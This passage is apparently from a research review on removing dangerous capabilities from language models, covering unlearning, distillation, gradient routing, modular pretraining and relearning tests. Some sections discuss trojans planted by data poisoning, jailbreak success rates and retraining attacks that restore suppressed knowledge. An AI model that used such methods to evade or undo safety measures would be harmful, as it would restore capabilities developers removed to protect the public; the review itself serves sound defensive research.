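Exclusive Unlearning with medical data caused severe losses outside medicine. OLMo-2-7B's score on grade-school math fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. Its score on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, fell less, from 76% to 48%. Many of the general questions that a model still answered after unlearning were about health or biology.

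This leftover knowledge could be dangerous. The harmful questions in the tests were far from medicine in the model's activations, and Sasaki and colleagues think that is why the model lost the ability to answer them. If they are right, the model might still answer a question about making a virus more transmissible, because that question could be close enough to medicine. Medical models are the most likely to keep dangerous biological knowledge, but testing them on general harmful requests provides little evidence of whether they do.

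Exclusive Unlearning also uses a forget set, but the model generates the text, so nobody has to collect it. This text has to represent what the model can do, and its coverage matters as much as a collected set's. When Sasaki and colleagues shortened the generated user messages from 64 tokens to 16, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.3% to 40%. Less varied text and passages from Wikipedia or a large general collection also gave worse results.

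The forgetting is also shallow. After further training on 400 examples of general instructions, about 40% of attacks succeeded. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities, and they recommend it only for specialized models that nobody will train further.

### Why not train a narrow model from the start?

A developer who wants a medical model could avoid unlearning by training a new network on medical text. Sasaki and colleagues trained a network from random weights on their retention data, and it scored close to 0% because it never learned to write. Forty thousand examples are far too few to learn a language from, so more medical text might have fixed that. But some skills may be hard to learn from narrow data, however much there is.

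*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task. The input is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and each corresponds to a fixed group of four digits among the other 64, which the network has to discover. When one switch is on, the right answer depends on whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it depends on whether the total number of ones across the four groups is odd or even.

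The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

To learn the combined task directly, a network has to find the right 16 of the 64 digits, out of about 490 trillion choices. Each simple task involves only four digits, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways, so the simple tasks are much easier to learn. Once a network can do the simple tasks, it only has to combine the answers. If three of the groups contain an odd number of ones and the fourth an even number, the total is odd. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster and more reliably than those with one, which fits the idea that they solve the simple tasks first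 and then combine the results.

If a developer's whitelist contains only the combined task, training on the whitelist alone fails. Training on the mixture works, but the network also learns four abilities that aren't on the whitelist. If it uses them to solve the combined task, removing them also removes its ability to do that task.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how common such strong effects are in real work. They note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. But such effects could be part of the reason the best systems for programming and math are broad models.

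### Cutting a broad model down

If a skill needs broad training, the developer can train a broad model and then cut it down. The obvious way is *pruning*, which means deleting neurons or other components that the desired task doesn't use. This is difficult because different skills can share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of these tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined task and briefly retrained the network on that task. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing the task they wanted to keep, a little training often recovered part of the other family's combined skill. How entangled the two skills were depended a lot on the network's random starting weights.

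Another method separated them better. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty called group lasso added to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights))

Training penalizes each neuron in proportion to the overall size of its weights. If a neuron does little for the wanted task, training shrinks all of its weights together. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, this penalty doesn't weaken as the weights get smaller, so it can remove whole neurons. After this training, the researchers could prune more of the network, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

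They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a Python specialist. The penalty made the model easier to prune, but pruning it without the penalty and retraining it on Python code seemed more efficient. Pruning and retraining also took less data than training a new model of the same size. But once the researchers had retrained the model for a while, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. Either the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or their fairly simple measure of importance couldn't find it. Some researchers try to address this problem by confining a capability to one part of a network during training.

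Michaud and colleagues didn't check whether the Python specialist had lost its other skills, so their experiment shows how to make a model smaller but doesn't show that the smaller model is safer. They also suggest that a narrow model as strong as a broad one may be impossible if the broad model's competence comes from a single general way of solving problems, rather than from many separate skills, in which case a developer should be able to copy out the useful ones.

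### Passing on only what the teacher shows

Another way to select abilities is *distillation*, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. AI companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. A teacher may still hold an ability in its weights after unlearning, but the student learns from the teacher's predictions, not its weights, so it might learn only the abilities that appear in those predictions.

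Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether behavior alone determines what a model can relearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their predictions were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. But a model that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found similar results in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A model can therefore imitate almost perfectly a model that never had an ability, yet retain much of that ability in its weights.

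A developer seldom has such a reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned one. Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** An existing method suppresses the unwanted ability. The main one they used makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.
2. **Noise.** A program makes a damaged copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random numbers.
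3. **Distill.** The damaged copy learns to imitate the unlearned model on a large amount of unlabeled text, until it does at least 95% as well on the abilities to be kept.

The second step uses the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the copy keeps 40% of each original weight and adds 6% of a random one. If both are 1, the student starts from entirely random weights. A larger α removes more of the hidden ability, but it also does more damage that distillation has to repair.

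The developer can therefore make a model more resistant to relearning by using more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the models about as resistant as ones trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that filtering and retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Getting halfway to that level of resistance took around 30% of the computing, which would still be a huge expense for a frontier model. A company that already plans to distill its model would need much less extra computing, since it could just unlearn before distilling.

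In arithmetic, the unlearning step reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Retraining on the forgotten operations restored them much more slowly after UNDO than after unlearning alone. This is one of the few demonstrations of removing a skill instead of facts. But the numbers multiplied went no higher than 20, so there were only 400 multiplications to forget, and the researchers could generate as many examples as they liked. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a skill whose examples are hard to collect.

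The results also depended on how well the first step worked. RMU suppressed the arithmetic less cleanly, leaving 7% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the wanted ones. The student trained from the RMU teacher relearned multiplication and division faster than students of the better teachers.

On the WMDP benchmark, the gains were smaller. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power. They used an α of only 0.25, because the model didn't recover with more noise, and they distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google originally used to train the model. An AI company could use far more computing power, so UNDO may work better at full scale,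 though this is still a prediction.

They also had trouble with the WMDP forget set. It differs from the retain set in many ways besides how dangerous the content is, and they suspect that unlearning methods were relying on those other differences. So they had a language model rewrite both sets as questions and answers in the same format. Distillation makes unlearning harder to reverse, but the developer still has to use examples to specify what to remove.

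### Leaving the forget data out of distillation

A developer could skip the unlearning step and distill an ordinary model on text that contains only the wanted subjects. This would be a true whitelist, but the student may still learn the unwanted capabilities. A preliminary experiment in the UNDO paper tested something close to this with simple children's stories. The text used for distillation contained none of the forget data, but the student still did well on that data.

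This is probably because a teacher's predictions contain more information than the text does. Suppose a company has data centers in Dublin and Oslo, and the developer wants to hide the one in Oslo. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions it but keeps "The company has a data center in Dublin." When the teacher predicts the last word, it may give Dublin a probability of 60% and Oslo 35%. The student learns to imitate both probabilities, so it learns about Oslo from a sentence that mentions only Dublin.

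How much leaks depends on how similar the contexts are. Leaving out the forget data did work with English and Korean, presumably because an English sentence seldom leads the teacher to predict Korean words. Most dangerous abilities are more like the data center example. For example, a harmless passage on how bacteria resist antibiotics could lead the teacher to assign some probability to a more dangerous continuation.

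Unlearning before distillation doesn't always prevent leaks either. In another test with children's stories, the researchers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a student model. The student could still relearn the ability easily.

### Failures that nobody has foreseen

Some unwanted behavior is so rare that no one knows it is there. Data poisoning, for example, can plant a *trojan*, a response to a secret trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in a forget set. Adversarial training, the usual way to fix failures, has a similar problem because it mostly helps against failures that an attack program can find. The program searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to them.

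Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried attacking the model's activations instead. They reasoned that activations represent ideas more abstractly than text does, so a small change to them might set off a failure even if nobody can find an input that does. Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into activations at some layer, and g the part that turns those activations into an output. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss on the correct output y as high as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to bring that loss down:

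minimize, over the weights, the sum over examples of [the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)]

The developer supplies only examples of good behavior, so this is also a way of specifying what to keep.

Attacking activations worked best on images. The researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier, then trained it on clean pictures. They measured how well each method balanced ordinary accuracy against resistance to 18 kinds of attack that the classifier hadn't trained on. Attacking activations improved this balance by 68% more than attacking the images did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch added to the picture, but only 1.5% for those triggered by something that occurs naturally in pictures. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, it was about 1%.

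For text generation, the results were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on good and bad examples along with eight trojans, then trained it further on good examples only, using two collections of conversations. In one, attacks on the activations helped the model forget harmful text. In the other, its ability to predict good and bad text rose and fell together. The effect on the same eight trojans was also opposite in the two collections, and with some settings the training made the trojans stronger. A developer who doesn't know about a trojan can't check whether training has weakened or strengthened it. The results also depend on which layer the developer attacks and how large a change the attacker can make, and nobody has a principled way to choose that size.

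Sheshadri and colleagues made the attacks more precise by having the attacker look for changes that produce a particular kind of bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request. Training against these attacks greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks. In one jailbreak, the user writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it. Its success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% after ordinary refusal training, while the model's MMLU score fell from 64% to 61%. But the method needs examples of the bad output, so the developer must again list what is unwanted. The original version, which needs no such list, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

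Later tests found that latent adversarial training is weak against some jailbreaks. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which proposes a rival version, tested it against five kinds. Three succeeded no more than 2% of the time, but PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 30% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time.

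Researchers are still developing the method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model on statements from a personality questionnaire while attacks push it toward agreeing with the undesirable ones. A few general traits would then replace a long list of harmful requests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes adversarial training more efficient, but tests it only on models that classify text and leaves open-ended generation for later work.

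### Which models could use a whitelist

A whitelist suits a model with a fixed job and good tests of that job, such as one that summarizes patient notes or tutors children in math. Omissions from a whitelist are also easier to catch than omissions from a forget set. Users soon notice and complain when something useful is missing, and the developer can add it, but perhaps nobody notices that a forget set left out something dangerous until somebody misuses it.

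The company should also run the model on its own computers and not let customers train it. Exclusive Unlearning is unsuitable for a model that people can download, since training on 400 ordinary examples undid much of its effect. UNDO would be a better choice for such a model, if it works as well on large models as it did on small ones. Both methods make the narrow model from a broad one, which somebody must first train and keep secure.

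Even a narrow job can require dangerous knowledge. A model that advises pharmacists must be able to identify lethal doses. A whitelist can stop this model from helping with a cyberattack, but it can't separate the helpful and harmful uses of the same drug knowledge.

For a general-purpose assistant, a list of what to keep would be almost as hard to write as a complete forget set. People ask such an assistant for help with tasks as different as checking a contract and explaining a blood test, and many of next year's requests will be ones nobody has made before. A retain set broad enough to cover all of these would also preserve the general knowledge and reasoning from which a model can rebuild dangerous abilities. Shortening the list to "everything harmless" would require the developer to specify what counts as harmful, which is also the difficulty in writing a forget set.

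## Can a capability be confined to one part of a network and removed there?

A developer who plans ahead can train a network to store much of a capability in a few chosen weights, then delete those weights. Finding the responsible parts of a finished network is harder, and the results so far are weaker. Both approaches need labeled examples, but missing labels do less harm when the developer plans ahead.

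### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so different skills often end up sharing neurons. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes preventing this during training by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 0 stops that part of the network from learning from that example, and a mask of 1 allows it. The network still uses all its weights to make predictions.

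Their unlearning procedure has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. **Route.** Train the network from scratch. On text labeled as part of the target capability, let the extra neurons learn normally but slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, a in the main network and b in the removable part, and its output on texts about viruses is a + b. The correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0. With a loss of ½(a + b − 1)² and a step size of ½, each training step moves every weight that is allowed to learn by half the remaining error.

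| Step | Virus text | Weights that learn | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Labeled | b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Unlabeled | a and b | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The output is now correct, so more virus texts change nothing, and deleting b leaves an output of only 0.25. If the developer had instead used the same label to filter the data, the labeled text would be gone, and a network with only the weight a would train on the unlabeled text. Repeated steps would raise a to 0.5, 0.75 and so on toward 1, so the filtered network would learn the whole ability from the text the filter missed.

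### Absorption

When part of a network has been assigned to a capability, what the network learns from unlabeled examples of that capability tends to be stored there too. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They suggest that labeled examples create features in the removable part that also reduce the error on related, unlabeled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

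Absorption matters because labels for a dangerous capability will almost certainly be incomplete. But it works only if the removable part responds to the unlabeled text. If b contributed nothing on some other kind of virus text, the output would be just a, and training would push a toward 1. So the labeled examples can be incomplete only if they share features with the text they leave out.

Results from an older design called DEMix support this explanation. DEMix has separate modules for labeled and unlabeled text and uses only one at a time, so the module for the target capability is never used on unlabeled examples. When Cloud and colleagues deleted that module, DEMix unlearned the capability only if every example had a label.

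Gradient routing did much better than filtering when labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering, even after retraining on 64 of them. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

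The labeled tree stories were a random sample, so they probably resembled the unlabeled ones closely. Two other experiments used much narrower labels. In one, the researchers sent the gradients for the single token "California" to one dimension of a model's activations. The tokens most associated with that dimension afterward included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". A developer trying to remove knowledge of California would want the model to lose its knowledge of Sacramento too, but not of the other states.

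In the other experiment, the researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons initially damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. When they excluded the 20 tokens from the measurement, the increase on biology was still 0.17.

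So a list of 20 words affected a model's predictions well beyond those words. But virology has an unusually distinctive vocabulary, and no such list exists for persuasion. Cloud and colleagues consider choosing which data to route for a broad capability an open problem.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as the removable part, and treats three kinds of text differently:

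| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | All | Removable part |
| Labeled as harmless | Main part | Main part |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The developer switches off the removable part of the network while training on the harmless text, which prepares the model to work without it. After training, the developer sets that part's weights to zero.

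The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that they had trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled. When 20% was unlabeled, that came to 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the main part. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

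Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and was higher in smaller models. Even when only 1% was unlabeled, masking left the model with less Spanish than filtering did at any given level of English. However, the masked model's English at the end of training was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through. A perfect filter would still be preferable, but nobody has one for a dangerous capability.

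In a more realistic test, the researchers next trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Each article got a single topic label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so an article on medicine could contain plenty of unlabeled biology. They compared masking with a weak filter that discarded only biology articles and a strict filter that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

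The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to match each result. A figure of 95% means that an ordinary model would do as well after 5% of its training.

| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to related subjects than the strict filter. It slowed learning of other subjects by about 5%, whereas the filters improved learning of those subjects because the training time saved went to other articles. But the weak filter removed almost as much biology as masking and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. A developer might reasonably prefer the weak filter unless the last few percent of biology matter, as they could for a model that learns a lot from a few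 missed documents.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring biology after masking took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU. These models were too small to answer WMDP's questions meaningfully, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

It is still unclear whether absorption fully explains these results. In the bilingual model, unlabeled Spanish changed the removable weights proportionally more than the main weights, as absorption predicts. But Spanish and English produced updates of similar size in the main weights, so update size doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into the main weights.

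### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

They trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. One GRAM model, with different modules switched on, closely matched five models trained on separately filtered data, and it took a fifth of the training compute. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, the largest of which was about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia models.

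When all the data had labels, training a model on filtered text and then adding a small adapter for each subject was simpler than GRAM and worked about as well. GRAM had a clear advantage when only half the data had labels. An ordinary model matched GRAM's predictions on the removed subjects after 60% of its training, but took 85% to match those of the filtered model or the model with adapters.

The 60% figure is well above zero partly because it reflects general language skills that help a model predict any text, including virology papers. Roland and colleagues haven't directly tested whether absorption explains GRAM's advantage. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they warn that harmful and useful abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily.

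All these methods require the developer to choose the target before training. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train a new model or try to locate the ability within the existing one.

### Finding the relevant parts after training

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, propose a method called LOCUS that searches a finished model. It works like this:

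1. **Locate the components.** Another model rewrites each hazardous question as a harmless one on the same topic. A program then swaps a component's activations between the two versions. The component matters if the harmless activations weaken the model's preference for the right answer to the hazardous question, or if the hazardous activations have the opposite effect on the harmless one. The program searches whole layers, then blocks within them, then individual weight matrices, keeping the top 20% each time. It marks 1% of the weights in the remaining matrices as editable.
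2. **Estimate the capability's directions.** For each pair of questions, the program subtracts the harmless activations from the hazardous ones to get a difference δ. It averages the matrices δδᵀ over all pairs and takes the leading eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the pairs differ most. It then removes any overlap with directions that ordinary text uses.
3. **Remove those directions.** If the columns of Q are the remaining directions, each located weight matrix W becomes W(I − λQQᵀ), where λ sets the strength of the removal.
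4. **Harden the result.** The program trains the editable weights for 100 steps to do worse on hazardous questions. It first removes the part of each gradient that would most affect ordinary text.

In the model with three weights, if W is (2, 2, 2), the only direction is (1, 0, 0) and λ is 1, the removal formula gives (0, 2, 2), the same result as training on that one forget example. LOCUS likewise leaves in place any relevant direction that the question pairs don't reveal.

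Das and Roy tested LOCUS on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry separately. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's questions, averaged over the three subjects. General ability is the share of original performance that a model kept, averaged over five other tests.

| Model | WMDP before (%) | WMDP, gradient ascent (%) | WMDP, LOCUS (%) | General ability, gradient ascent (%) | General ability, LOCUS (%) |
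|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 87.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.7 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 86.8 | 95.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.7 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 88.1 | 95.5 |

LOCUS caused much less collateral damage than gradient ascent for about the same forgetting, but Qwen kept more than a third of its accuracy above chance. The capability was concentrated in some components but not confined to them. The top 20% of components accounted for 47% to 58% of the measured effect, depending on the model. Editing the located components lowered accuracy more than editing the same number of random ones, especially when few were edited, so the search did find relevant components.

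The forgetting was partly reversible. When Das and Roy trained Qwen on 100 biology questions, its accuracy on the subject rose from 37.8% to 44.5% in 25 steps and to 58.4% in 100 steps. Its original accuracy was 64.8%. When gradient ascent had been used to make the model forget instead, accuracy recovered to 61.0% within 25 steps.

LOCUS needs examples at every stage. For each subject, Das and Roy divided WMDP's questions at random:

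| Stage | Hazardous examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locating components | 20% of the questions | A rewritten version of each |
| Estimating directions | 30% | A rewritten version of each, plus 2,048 others |
| Hardening | 30% | Another 2,048 |
| Final test | 20% | Five general tests |

LOCUS was built using 80% of the WMDP questions and tested on the remaining 20%. This is an easier test than WMDP's designers intended, because they meant the questions to be kept out of the forget set. The results show that forgetting spreads from some WMDP questions to others, which may share their style and emphasis, but they don't show what happens to hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't ask about.

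### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* seems to offer a way to find the relevant parts with fewer labels, because training it doesn't require anyone to label which text is dangerous. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features appear to correspond to recognizable subjects.

Researchers use labels to choose which features to suppress. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes an early method that found features often active on the forget set, then held them at a fixed value whenever they became active, whatever the context. The paper proposes making the intervention depend on the context instead.

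*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also used examples to choose which layer to edit. The researchers tested six of the 26 layers of a small Gemma model, suppressing features associated with WMDP's cybersecurity documents in one layer at a time. They chose layer 3, where suppression reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions the most. Both the forget set and the test questions therefore influenced which layer they edited.

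*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares unlearning with features chosen using forget data and unlearning with random features, which shows how much the forget data contributed. The chosen features were the 64 at each of three layers that responded most strongly to forget data relative to retain data. Unlearning with them left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 26.8%, close to guessing, compared with 30.2% for 64 random features from the same dictionary. The MMLU score was also slightly lower with the chosen features, at 60.3% compared with 61.7%.

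A developer could try to avoid forget data by reading descriptions of the features and choosing the dangerous ones to remove. But people or other models write those descriptions by looking at texts that activate each feature. Somebody would still have to recognize the relevant features and check that no others carry the same capability.

### Does understanding the network replace the forget set?

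Interpretability research tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. In practice, researchers still need examples of an ability to find the part of the network responsible for it, though once they had found that part, they could delete it without listing everything it does. LOCUS requires more of its examples than gradient ascent does, because each hazardous question must have a harmless counterpart and a right answer. Such examples would be hard to create for persuasion, which has no right answers to score.

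Researchers are also uncertain how much it helps to know where a model stores knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which unlearning succeeded or failed regardless of whether it targeted the weights that localization methods identified. Comparing one localization method with another can't resolve this, since both may be wrong. *LACUNA* therefore fixes where a model will store certain knowledge before training the model on it, so researchers know the correct location.

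The effect of entangled knowledge within a model seems clearer. With the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found consistently better trade-offs in models that kept different knowledge more separate. This is one reason to separate knowledge during training.

The best argument for interpretability here is that a mechanism may cover cases the examples don't. If a model adds numbers with a single mechanism, a few hundred sums might be enough to find it, and disabling it would also stop the model from doing sums that weren't among the examples. Researchers would then only need enough examples to find the mechanism, not examples of everything it can do.

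Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They trained three models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, using a single sentence format. In one version, they changed only the MLP layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport. In others, they changed the components that most directly affect the answer, or the whole model. When asked multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

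These edits were also harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information in models with the lookup edits, compared with up to 63% in models with edits to the components closest to the answer. Changing the stored fact apparently works better than changing how the model expresses it.

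However, the researchers found the lookup layers by training classifiers on athletes whose sports were already known, and their edits covered only athletes they had named. Editing those layers extended forgetting to a new question format but not to facts missing from the forget set. A body of knowledge such as virology may consist of thousands of separately stored facts, so finding where a model looks them up doesn't identify which ones to remove. The approach is more promising for skills that follow a general rule, but these experiments didn't test such a skill.

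In LOCUS, removing biology from Qwen barely changed its accuracy on chemistry (59.9% to 59.3%) or cybersecurity (61.7% to 61.2%). Das and Roy count this as a success because they wanted to affect only biology, but it also means that the directions they removed were specific to the subject of the examples. Knowledge of any branch of biology that a developer's questions left out might therefore survive, just as chemistry did. Das and Roy's random split can't detect this, because questions from every branch can end up in every stage. A more demanding test would keep one branch of biology out of the search and the hardening, then test the model on it.

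## How can anyone check that a capability is gone without a dataset for it?

Nobody can be completely sure that a capability is gone, because a test is also a finite set of examples and can have the same gaps as a forget set. Researchers can get stronger evidence by trying to bring the capability back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, counts a capability as completely gone if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it.

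### Which model to compare with

The standard amounts to a ratio:

restoration ratio = (cost of restoring the capability in the unlearned model) / (cost of creating it in a model that never had it)

Complete removal means a ratio of about 1. *Beyond Data Filtering* used the strictly filtered model as the comparison in its Wikipedia experiments. The ratio for biology was 1 after gradient masking and 0.14 after RMU.

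Few developers can make this comparison. They would need a second model with the same design and the same training except for the capability in question, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Most researchers therefore use benchmarks and other substitutes. Because they share no standard, their results are hard to compare.

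The second model, which serves as the comparison, also depends on a description of the target. Suppose a developer filters out virology papers but overlooks recorded virology lectures. The comparison model learns some virology from the lectures and needs little training to learn the rest, so the ratio makes unlearning look more effective than it was. There may be no suitable comparison model for an ability that a model can derive from ordinary knowledge. A model trained on everything else would develop the ability anyway, and a model too weak to develop it would be a poor comparison because it would learn most things more slowly.

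Researchers can also only measure the effort needed to restore a capability with methods they have tried, and an untried method might take less. Shah and colleagues say that researchers still dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge, but consider it worthwhile to make the knowledge somewhat harder to restore, particularly in models that a company keeps on its own computers.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

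Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test for hidden facts without a second model. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, then

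I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where I is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
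2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V, and retrain the model on T.
4. Test the model on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to hold back its answers, practice at answering the questions in T may also make it answer those in V. If the information is gone, T can't supply it. The result is a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

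Suppose V contains 157 questions with four options each. The original model gets 120 right after retraining. The unlearned model gets 45 right before retraining and 108 after, so the recovery rate is 108/120, or 90%. But guessing alone would produce about 39 right answers, a recovery rate of about 33%. Subtracting those 39 from both retrained scores gives an adjusted recovery rate of 69/81, or 85%.

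Deeb and Roger put 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, answers to MMLU questions, and answers to selected WMDP questions. They presented the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

The model had learned all these facts in its main training. When unlearning was mild enough that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained questions, the recovery rate for these facts was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower that accuracy to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

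They also checked that the attack could find facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

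The attack can still miss hidden facts. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, recovering the facts in T might not help recover those in V. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, linear probes found correct answers in models that seemed to have lost a skill, but Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models, even though jailbreaks can still get the answers out of them.

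Some unlearning methods are designed to make retraining difficult, so this test could miss information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger tried the attack on one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's activations for harmful text. After a wider search for good training settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they retrained the original model. Anyone who tests such a method has to try many settings, because a failed attack may only mean that the settings were wrong.

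### A correction about facts added by fine-tuning

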